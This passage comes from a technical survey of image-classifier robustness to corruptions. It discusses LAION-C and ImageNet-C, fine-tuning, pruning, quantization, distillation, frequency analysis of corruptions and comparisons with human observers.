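Li and colleagues gave three reasons to regard LAION-C as less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. When they searched the LAION dataset for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar pictures. They also tested models on both sets with the same 16 categories and found that scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but were lower and more varied on LAION-C. Finally, they measured how far each test set lies from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance. This summarizes the features of each image set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then computes

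$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With features from a CLIP ViT-B, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The search shows that such images exist in LAION but not how common they are. The argument from difficulty is the weakest. Li and colleagues adjusted the distortions until either people or a ViT-B scored no better than chance at the highest intensity, where stickers cover 92% of the object on average. A test like this can be hard because the distortions destroy information, even if they are familiar. The feature distance is better evidence, but telling how much of the 40 comes from corruption would require the distance for clean ImageNet photographs.

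### Results on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 models. To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information, they took a ViT-H/14 pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after, next to the best human observer and the best result for each distortion in their published list of models:

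| Distortion | ViT-H/14 before | ViT-H/14 after | Best human | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

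Accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed, going from 99.8% before to 99.2% after. The "before" values for shapes and stickers are doubtful, because the same paper's breakdown by intensity instead averages to about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers. The gains of 10 to 43 points show how much exposure to the exact test distortions can help. Ordinary web images provide much weaker exposure, since only some are damaged, and not by the program that makes the test images.

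The human results come from 19 students who classified 11,400 images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students saw each one. The best single model, a very large ViT called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. The 55.2% listed for the best human combines the highest individual score on each distortion.

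The best models match people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and beat them easily on the other three. This does not mean that they see as people do. Li and colleagues measured how far models and people fail on the same images with

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.52, so agreement on 70% of images gives a $\kappa$ of 0.375. The measured $\kappa$ values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognize covered objects partly from the remaining background.

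### What the exposure argument explains

Zero-shot web-trained models score 9 to 12 points higher on ImageNet-C than expected from their clean accuracy, and exposure would be a good explanation for this. The fine-tuned models show no such advantage for exposure to explain, although fine-tuning may have erased one.

Web pretraining also gives moderate-sized models no clear advantage on the new distortions. Li and colleagues report that a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 47.1% on LAION-C. A ConvNeXt-B pretrained on LAION scores 42.3%, although its clean accuracy is 2 points higher. Among larger models, the ViT-L/14 pretrained on OpenAI's pairs scores 57.8% and the even larger ViT-H/14 pretrained on LAION-2B scores 57.3%. These two designs also scored about the same on ImageNet-C in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

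The two benchmarks rank models similarly overall. Across 40 models, Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.66, so about five out of six pairs of models are in the same order on both. ImageNet-C therefore still separates better models from worse ones, even if web data contain its corruptions.

Image generators mostly produce clean pictures, so training on synthetic images indirectly tests whether corrupted training images improve robustness. According to *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a CLIP model trained on real images correctly classified 44% of pictures with shot noise, compared with 20% for one trained on synthetic images. The paper attributes such gaps to the corruptions in real data. But SynCLR, which also learned its features from synthetic images, reached 43% on the same test, so a lack of corrupted training images can't fully explain the gap.

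A direct test would remove the noisy, blurred and compressed images from a web dataset, retrain the same network on the remaining images and compare the two versions on ImageNet-C. No one seems to have run this experiment.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images raised accuracy on corrupted images. Hwang and colleagues studied what happens when the new dataset is much smaller. They used eight variants of ImageNet: ImageNetV2, -A, -R, -Sketch, -Cartoon, -Drawing, -C and ObjectNet. They fine-tuned a network on one of them, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each of the eight. If $A^{(j)}_{\text{pre}}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ before fine-tuning and $A^{(j)}_i$ is the accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the robustness improvement is

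$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A^{(j)}_i - A^{(j)}_{\text{pre}}\right)$$

The final score is the average over all eight choices of $i$. For ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 1.3 points with ImageNet-1k training, but lowered it by 5.5 points with ImageNet-21k pretraining, 38.0 points with pretraining on OpenAI's image-text pairs, and 38.1 points with pretraining on LAION-2B. All four networks had already trained on ImageNet-1k.

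Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and then tested on ImageNet-C:

| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only, strong augmentation | 56.0% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, strong augmentation | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 62.6% | 45.7% |
| LAION-2B | 63.0% | 41.8% |

The networks had therefore trained on the clean originals of their test images, so the losses of the two web-pretrained models are more surprising and the gains of the others are less meaningful.

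Fine-tuning can do this because it only lowers the error on the new images. Features that those images don't require can drift, and a small dataset requires few features. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a zero-shot ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B to recognize 196 kinds of car, its ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 41.6% to 2.9%. The accuracy of a version pretrained on only 100 million pairs fell from 27.3% to 20.8%. They also found that using fewer ImageNet images per category made the damage worse.

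This doesn't explain why larger web datasets make a network more fragile. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the web-pretrained models learned the new data more slowly than a supervised one and lost robustness early. Hwang and colleagues found one layer whose features changed especially strongly, but freezing it made the loss of robustness larger (−50.1 instead of −38.1).

The size of the collapse depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. The LAION-2B model lost 38.1 points in the main experiments, which used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, but 4.8 points with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001. The two web-pretrained models were still the least robust after fine-tuning, but the largest losses reflect poorly chosen settings more than an unavoidable effect of web data.

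### Limiting the loss

Linear probing and LoRA both keep the pretrained weights fixed, but LoRA trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. LP-FT trains a linear probe first and then the whole network.

Other methods let all the weights move but hold them near their starting point $\theta_0$. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss,

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

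where $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was to the pretrained network. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalizes changes in the network's outputs.

WiSE-FT needs no change to the training. It averages the weights before and after fine-tuning,

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

with an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that the user has to choose. The model soup that Hwang and colleagues tested averages four sets of weights: the pretrained ones and those from ordinary fine-tuning, EWC and LwF.

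These are the average changes in accuracy for ViT-B/16 on the eight-set benchmark, with SGD:

| Method | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
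| Linear probe | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

For networks pretrained on ImageNet, averaging weights works best and even improves robustness. For the LAION-2B model, only methods that barely change the pretrained weights avoid a large loss of robustness. Linear probing is one such method, but it tends to be less accurate on the new task itself. This drawback may be small for the strongest recent models, since PEcore reached an mCE of 22.7% in the linear-probe comparison by Siméoni and colleagues.

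## Pruning, quantization and distillation

Compression reduces the memory or computation a trained network needs, so that it can run on a phone or a robot. It also gives researchers a way to study model size. In the earlier size comparisons, they trained each network separately. In compression studies, they shrink one large network and check whether it loses more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones.

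### Removing the smallest weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually those closest to zero already. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02, −0.7 and 0.1. Removing the three closest to zero leaves 0.9, 0.4 and −0.7. If all six inputs are 1, the output changes only from 0.67 to 0.60. The share of weights removed, here 50%, is called the sparsity.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned ResNet-50s step by step during training on ImageNet. They published accuracy for 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C types, leaving out snow, frost and motion blur. Averaged by group, their results are:

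| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Three noise types | Nine other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 43.8% | 52.9% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 39.9% | 50.8% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 29.7% | 47.8% |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy on noisy images falls by 14 points and on the other types by 5. Impulse noise is the worst case, with a fall from 42.2% to 25.3%. (The paper's text names shot noise instead, but its own list of results contradicts that.)

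Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning makes networks much more sensitive to corruption, which is clearly true for noise but less clearly for corruption in general. Average accuracy over all 12 corruption types falls by 7.3 points, and the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet-1k networks predicts a fall of about 7 points from the loss of clean accuracy alone. The pruned network is therefore about as robust on average as an ordinary network with 72.6% clean accuracy. The noise may have been milder than in the standard files, since the unpruned ResNet-50 gets 45% of the Gaussian noise images right, compared with about 29% in the original ImageNet-C results.

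Hooker and colleagues also looked for the clean images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity and found the images whose most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% sparsity, this was true of 5,136 of the 50,000 validation images. Volunteers then labelled a sample without knowing which images were affected. Images that required telling similar categories apart made up 43.6% of the affected images and 8.9% of the rest, while visibly degraded photographs were about equally common in both groups (13.7% and 14.4%). Pruning seems to harm the classification of images that were already difficult, such as noisy ones.

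### How far a network can be pruned

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) studied prune potential, the largest share of a network that can be removed without its accuracy falling more than half a percentage point below the original's. They measured it on clean images and on each corruption type at severity 3, then averaged the corruption results. They pruned either single weights or whole filters. Filter pruning speeds up a network more on ordinary hardware but is harder to do without losing accuracy.

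| Network | Dataset | Part removed | Prune potential, clean | Prune potential, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | weights | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| WideResNet-16-8 | CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| WideResNet-16-8 | CIFAR-10 | filters | 86.2% | 75.7% |
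| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | weights | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The averages hide large differences between corruption types. For ResNet-20, JPEG compression hardly changed how accuracy varied with sparsity, but the prune potential dropped to almost zero under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected changes in the images are likely.

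Using the same half-point margin for clean and corrupted images makes the test on corrupted images stricter. On the line relating clean to corrupted accuracy for the 24 ImageNet-1k networks, a half-point drop in clean accuracy from around 75% corresponds to a drop of about 0.9 points on corrupted images. A pruned ImageNet network can therefore pass the clean test and fail the corrupted one even if it is as robust as its clean accuracy predicts. This explains some of the gap in prune potential between clean and corrupted images, but not a prune potential near zero under noise.

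Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine of the corruption types to training and to the retraining after each pruning step. This restored much of the lost prune potential, although it stayed low for some held-out types. The held-out types came from the same four groups as the nine used in training, so the researchers expected worse results on new kinds of corruption.

### Pruned networks that match or beat the original

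In *A Winning Hand* (2021), Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues argued that such losses come from the pruning method. They pruned five networks to sparsities of 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% with six methods, trained each combination five times on CIFAR-10, and tested on CIFAR-10-C:

| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, against the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Prune once after training, then train a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
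| Gradual magnitude pruning | Remove weights in steps during training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, reset the remaining weights to early values, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning rate rewinding | Train, prune, keep the trained weights but restart the learning rate schedule, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Edge-popup | Leave weights at their random starting values and learn which to remove | Clearly higher |
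| Biprop | As edge-popup, but with only two possible weight values | Clearly higher |

The last four methods build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can do equally well. Both rewinding methods also raised clean accuracy slightly, which may explain some of their gain on corrupted images. Edge-popup and biprop, however, showed effective robustness, sometimes gaining accuracy on corrupted images while losing a little on clean ones, and Diffenderfer and colleagues did not know why.

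Larger networks tolerated heavy pruning by edge-popup and biprop better than smaller ones. The effect of pruning also depended on the type of corruption. On test images with added patterns of a single spatial frequency, these two methods lowered the error of an eight-layer network by up to 50 points for some frequencies, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 points for others.

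Their best single network, a WideResNet-18 trained with AugMix and with about 95% of its weights removed, classified 91.2% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly. This was over two points better than an unpruned ResNeXt-29 trained with AugMix, but the pruned network started out larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pruning from that of size. An ensemble of six pruned networks reached 92.75%. Half of them were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. The ensemble takes 54 MB, compared with 94 MB for the previous best model, but this saving requires hardware that can skip the zeroed weights.

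### Why the pruning results differ

The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker and colleagues found that gradual magnitude pruning reduces robustness, and Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same.

The pruning method can't fully explain the conflict with Liebenwein and colleagues. After each pruning step, they kept the trained weights and repeated the original learning rate schedule, which matches the definition of learning rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that this method improves robustness, but Liebenwein and colleagues found that the prune potential of ResNet-20 was much lower on corrupted images.

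Spare capacity probably affects how much prune potential a network loses. ResNet-20 is very small, with about 270,000 weights, while the WideResNet has about 11 million and lost only 2.3 points of prune potential when its weights were pruned. But VGG16 is at least as large in its usual form and lost 17 points, so the number of weights alone isn't enough to predict the loss.

The effect of pruning also depends on the dataset. Hooker and colleagues found that removing 90% of the weights reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on ImageNet. The six-method comparison used only CIFAR-10, where a pruned network has more spare capacity. On ImageNet-C, Yang and colleagues list weaker results for two methods that use sparse subnetworks. These methods classify 38.7% and 40.6% of the images correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Without the clean accuracies,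 it is unclear whether even the better method gained effective robustness.

The measures also differ. The six-method comparison averages its gains over all corruption types, so large improvements on some types can hide losses on others. The prune potential, however, drops as soon as one type gets worse by half a point. Evaluating the same pruned networks with both measures would help settle the question.

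### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 32. A common scheme divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \operatorname{round}(w/s)$$

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so $s$ is 1/127 and a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.299. With 4 bits, they run from −7 to 7, so $s$ is 1/7 and the same weight becomes 0.286.

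Hooker and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.2 or 0.6 points, depending on the scheme, but didn't test the quantized networks on corrupted images. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, did so for DeiT-S. They rounded its weights without any retraining, which shrank the 4-bit version from 84 MB to 26 MB. The corruption column averages contrast and the three noise types at severity 5:

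| Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Average over four corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

When DeiT-S is quantized to 4 bits, its accuracy falls by 5.6 points under contrast, 4.3 under Gaussian noise, 4.1 under shot noise and 3.9 under impulse noise. Based on the fall in clean accuracy, the expected loss is only about 2 points. At 3 bits, the expected accuracy on these corruptions is roughly 24%, twice the measured value. Unquantized DeiT-S therefore seems more robust than the quantized version at equal clean accuracy. However, the paper lists only the corruptions that suffered most, so the average loss over all 15 types must be smaller.

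The loss also grew with severity, probably because corruption narrows the correct category's lead over the others, so a small rounding error changes the answer more often.

Quantization reduced ResNet-50's file size only from 98 to 91 MB, so most of its weights evidently kept their full precision. Its accuracy under impulse noise fell by just 0.15 points, but the ResNet-50 results provide little evidence about the effects of quantization.

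Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy lost to quantization by adding a small trainable component to the final classification layer and training it on 5% of the clean ImageNet training images. For DeiT-S, it recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under contrast but at most 0.4 points under noise. For ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under impulse noise by 7.4 points, although quantization had caused almost no loss. That gain can't come from repairing rounding errors, so retraining the last layer apparently helped for some other reason. Testing the same addition on the unquantized networks would show how large this other effect is.

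### Quantizing image-text models

Quantizing a model to 8 bits may improve its corruption robustness. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantized ten image-text models, including several versions of CLIP, with 16 methods. Half of the methods only round the trained model, and half also retrain it briefly on 1,000 captioned images. For 8-bit weights and activations, they report an average relative gain of 8.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Results on natural shifts such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A got slightly worse.

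The gain warrants caution because it counts only the runs that lost less than 2% of their clean accuracy, which leaves out the failures. Across the whole study, 44% of the evaluations without retraining and 25% of those with retraining lost more than 5% of their accuracy. The corruption test also covers only Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness and contrast, all at severity 3. The stated contrast setting, a factor of 1.5, suggests that contrast was raised, whereas ImageNet-C lowers it. The 8.9% figure is also ambiguous, because the text describes a gain in robustness while the matching chart describes a change in the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. If it refers to the gap, a 10-point gap would shrink to about 9 points.

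Bouguerra and colleagues proposed that quantization filters out fine detail. They split the network's features into directions, ordered by how much the features vary along them, and compared the signal with the rounding error in each direction $k$:

$$\mathrm{SQNR}_k = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{variance of the signal along } k}{\text{average squared rounding error along } k}$$

If the average squared error is 0.01 in every direction, a direction with variance 1 has a signal-to-error ratio of 20 decibels, while one with variance 0.01 has a ratio of 0 decibels, meaning its error is as large as its signal. The quantized model therefore has to rely on the high-variance directions, which supposedly carry coarse shapes rather than the fine detail that noise disturbs.

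In tests on one CLIP model, quantization improved classification from the eight strongest directions and worsened it from the weaker ones. But these tests used clean ImageNet images, so they don't show that the effect protects against corruption. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the 4-bit DeiT-S results, because noise was among the corruptions that hurt that model most. The two studies differ in bit width, model, dataset and severity, and much of the 8-bit evidence comes from models that were briefly retrained after rounding, so the retraining might have produced some of the gain.

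Spare capacity seems to matter for quantization, as it does for pruning. The models that lost the most accuracy when quantized without retraining also lost the most when weights were randomly switched off (a correlation of 0.91). Training data also affected how much quantization hurt. It hurt a small CLIP model trained on LAION images more than one of the same size trained on OpenAI's image-text pairs, but the larger versions didn't differ.

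*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* also tested 4-bit rounding, using a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. Rounding increased the model's accuracy loss under mild blur by 3 points. With only 100 test samples, that is three more wrong answers and could easily be chance.

### Training a small network on a large one's outputs

Distillation, the teacher-student training described earlier, compresses a network when the student is much smaller than the teacher. The student usually learns from the correct labels as well. Suppose the teacher gives a picture the scores 4 for "tabby cat", 2 for "tiger cat" and 0 for "teapot". Converted to probabilities, these are 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 4 first gives 51%, 31% and 19%, which tells the student more about which categories look alike. A typical loss is

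$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the teacher's opinion and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Wang and colleagues compared a BiT-50 distilled from a BiT-152 with a BiT-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned. The distilled network had an mCE of 52.8%, and the fine-tuned one had 70.6%. They took this as evidence that distillation improves corruption robustness and that a large model is better used as a teacher than run directly.

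But clean accuracy was 82.8% for the distilled network and 73.6% for the fine-tuned one. On the line for the 24 ImageNet-1k networks, that difference predicts a gain of about 19 points on corrupted images, while the difference in mCE corresponds to only about 14. The distilled network lies almost exactly on the line, so it has no effective robustness. The fine-tuned network is one of the BiTs that probably scored too low in this survey because of preprocessing, so a fair comparison would give a much smaller gap.

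Distillation still looks useful for getting a better small network. In the same survey, the distilled BiT-50 has almost the same clean accuracy and mCE as ResNeXt-101, with about a fifth of the parameters.

The closest comparison at matched clean accuracy is the ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues trained with DeiT-S as its teacher. Distillation raised its clean accuracy by 0.4 points and its accuracy on corrupted images by 1.4 points. The clean accuracy gain predicts about 0.8 of those 1.4 points, and the remaining 0.6 is too small to count as evidence that distillation transferred the teacher's robustness.

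A distilled student can also be less robust than its teacher. The three smaller DINOv2 models were distilled from the largest one. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the largest model's accuracy on corrupted images is about 10 points higher than its clean accuracy predicts, while the smallest model's is about 4 points higher. These figures are rough because the test included four extra corruption types. The smallest model has about a fiftieth of the teacher's parameters, so its lower robustness may come from its size rather than from distillation. Comparing it with a network of the same size and similar clean accuracy, pretrained without the teacher, would help to separate the two effects.

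## Results by corruption type, and comparisons with human observers

The pruned ResNet-50s of Hooker and colleagues lost far more accuracy on noise than on the other corruption types, a difference that doesn't show up in an average over all types. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can also fail on quite different images, and a training method can raise average accuracy while making accuracy on some corruption types much worse.

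### Coarse and fine detail

The Fourier transform represents a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a direction, a strength and a frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. In natural photographs, most of the strength is in the low frequencies.

Gaussian noise adds the same expected strength at every frequency, so it overwhelms fine detail first. For example, if a coarse pattern has strength 100, a fine one has strength 2, and the noise has strength 5 at both frequencies, the noise is a twentieth as strong as the coarse pattern but two and a half times as strong as the fine one.

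Blur weakens the fine patterns and leaves the coarse ones almost unchanged. Contrast loss does something else. If $m$ is the picture's average brightness and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1, the low-contrast version of a picture $X$ is $m + k(X - m)$. The change to the picture is therefore

$$C(X) - X = -(1-k)(X - m)$$

Lowering an image's contrast amounts to adding a fainter, inverted copy of the image, so most of the change is coarse, like most of the image. Fog also lowers contrast and adds a smooth, bright haze. The digital group includes both contrast loss, which is coarse, and pixelation, which mostly affects fine detail.

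In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how each corruption in CIFAR-10-C changes an image by subtracting the clean images from the corrupted ones. The changes from noise were relatively concentrated at high frequencies, while those from fog and contrast loss were concentrated at low frequencies.

### Adding one frequency at a time

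To find out which frequencies disturb a network, Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to the test images and counted the errors:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a pattern with one frequency and direction, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values sum to 1. The number $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. A "Fourier heat map" shows the error rate for each pattern, with the coarsest patterns in the centre.

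The ImageNet tests used patterns with a strength of 15.7, which changes a typical pixel by about 7% of the brightness range (15.7/224). An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the coarsest patterns. Some patterns of this strength reduced its accuracy to below 30%, and some at a strength of 24 reduced it to below 10%, although people could still recognize the objects.

Training a ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise reduced its errors under the finer patterns but increased them under the coarsest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarially. Liu, Dong and colleagues likewise found that adversarially trained ImageNet models rely more on low frequencies than ordinary ones.

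A heat map describes one trained network and may not apply to others. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity from the gradient of the network with respect to its input pixels. They found that the frequencies a network was sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that fine noise hurt ResNet-50 most and coarse noise hurt ViT most.

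### Why a gain on noise can cost accuracy on fog

A network that trains on noisy pictures learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure, which fog and contrast loss then alter. Yin and colleagues tested this with five ResNet-50s. One had ordinary training and one trained with Gaussian noise. Two had a fixed filter in front, either a low-pass filter that removes fine detail or a high-pass filter that removes coarse patterns. The last trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes from which they had removed the brightness and contrast changes. These are accuracies averaged over the five severities:

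| Images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 54.1% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
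| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 types | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 58.8% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 25 points but lowered it by 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. The low-pass filter gave the worst results on fog and contrast but the best on all three blurs, because the network never had the fine detail that blur removes.

The high-pass filter improved ImageNet accuracy on fog and contrast. The paper's main text describes the filter as harmful on every corruption, which is true of the CIFAR-10-C results but not these. The ImageNet filter removed only the coarsest patterns, including each image's average brightness, which may be why it helped with fog.

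AutoAugment had the best average but did worse than the ordinary network on zoom blur. Zoom blur was the hardest corruption type for the ordinary network, and only the low-pass filter improved performance on it.

The size of an improvement can also depend on which average is used. On CIFAR-10-C, training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9% but lowered mCE, measured here relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, only from 100% to 98%. mCE fell so little partly because the noise-trained network misclassified 28% of foggy images, compared with 10% for the ordinary network, and mCE counts this as a 2.8-fold increase in error.

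The hardest corruption type depends on how the test images are stored. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, without the JPEG compression of the standard ImageNet-C files, and their ResNet-50 classified 43% of noisy images correctly. Zhang's ResNet-50 classified only 29% correctly, and noise was its worst group. Compression probably makes noise harder to handle, although other processing differences could contribute. Hooker and colleagues reported almost the same accuracies as Yin and colleagues on the same 12 corruption types for their unpruned ResNet-50, so they probably tested on uncompressed images too, which would explain why noise looked mild in their results.

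### When matching the frequencies is not enough

Frequency alone doesn't explain robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise in which each frequency had the strength that fog typically adds there. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% under the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% under the heaviest, even though the network had become less sensitive to added coarse patterns.

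They suggested that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content in natural images is at low frequencies. The matched noise also lacks fog's spatial arrangement, since it copies only fog's strength at each frequency.

In another experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained on all the available corruption types except one and tested on the missing one:

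| Type left out of training | Ordinary training | Trained on the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 94.5% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 90.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% |

Accuracy on the three blurs rose by 14 to 28 points. Other blurs remained in the training set, so the network had trained on corruptions similar to the one left out. Few of the other types resemble fog, and accuracy on it barely rose, although there was also less room for improvement.

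### People against three networks in 2018

People handle many unfamiliar distortions without practice. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three ImageNet-trained convolutional networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). They tested 12 image changes, including uniform noise, rotation, lower contrast, low-pass filtering (blur) and "eidolons", which jumble local detail.

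Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. They then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or bottle. Most experiments had five or six participants, and the experiments had 82,880 trials in total. To get a network's answer, the researchers added up its probabilities for all the ImageNet categories within each everyday category.

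People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People were slightly better on low contrast and much better on uniform noise, low-pass and high-pass filtering, rotation and eidolons. The networks increasingly favoured certain labels as the distortion grew, and ResNet-152 labelled nearly every picture with strong uniform noise a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, including blur. But a network trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, although the two look very similar to people. Even a network trained on eight types of image, including one of the two noises, correctly classified only 11% to 14% of pictures with the second noise, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70%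 for a network trained on that second noise.

This looks inconsistent with the 90% on left-out impulse noise in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But the experiments differ in image size, noise strength and training set, and the CIFAR-10 network had trained on two other noise types. Training on corruptions similar to the test corruption evidently helps in some settings, but it doesn't guarantee that robustness will transfer.

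### The advantages that closed by 2021

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks. They tested 90 people on 17 image sets, 12 of them adapted from the 2018 experiments, and kept the 200-millisecond viewing time.

The best networks now beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, high-pass filtering, contrast, rotation and all three eidolon sets. So most of the human advantages measured in 2018 disappeared within three years. People still do better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and low-pass filtering, which is the only one of these five that resembles an ImageNet-C corruption.

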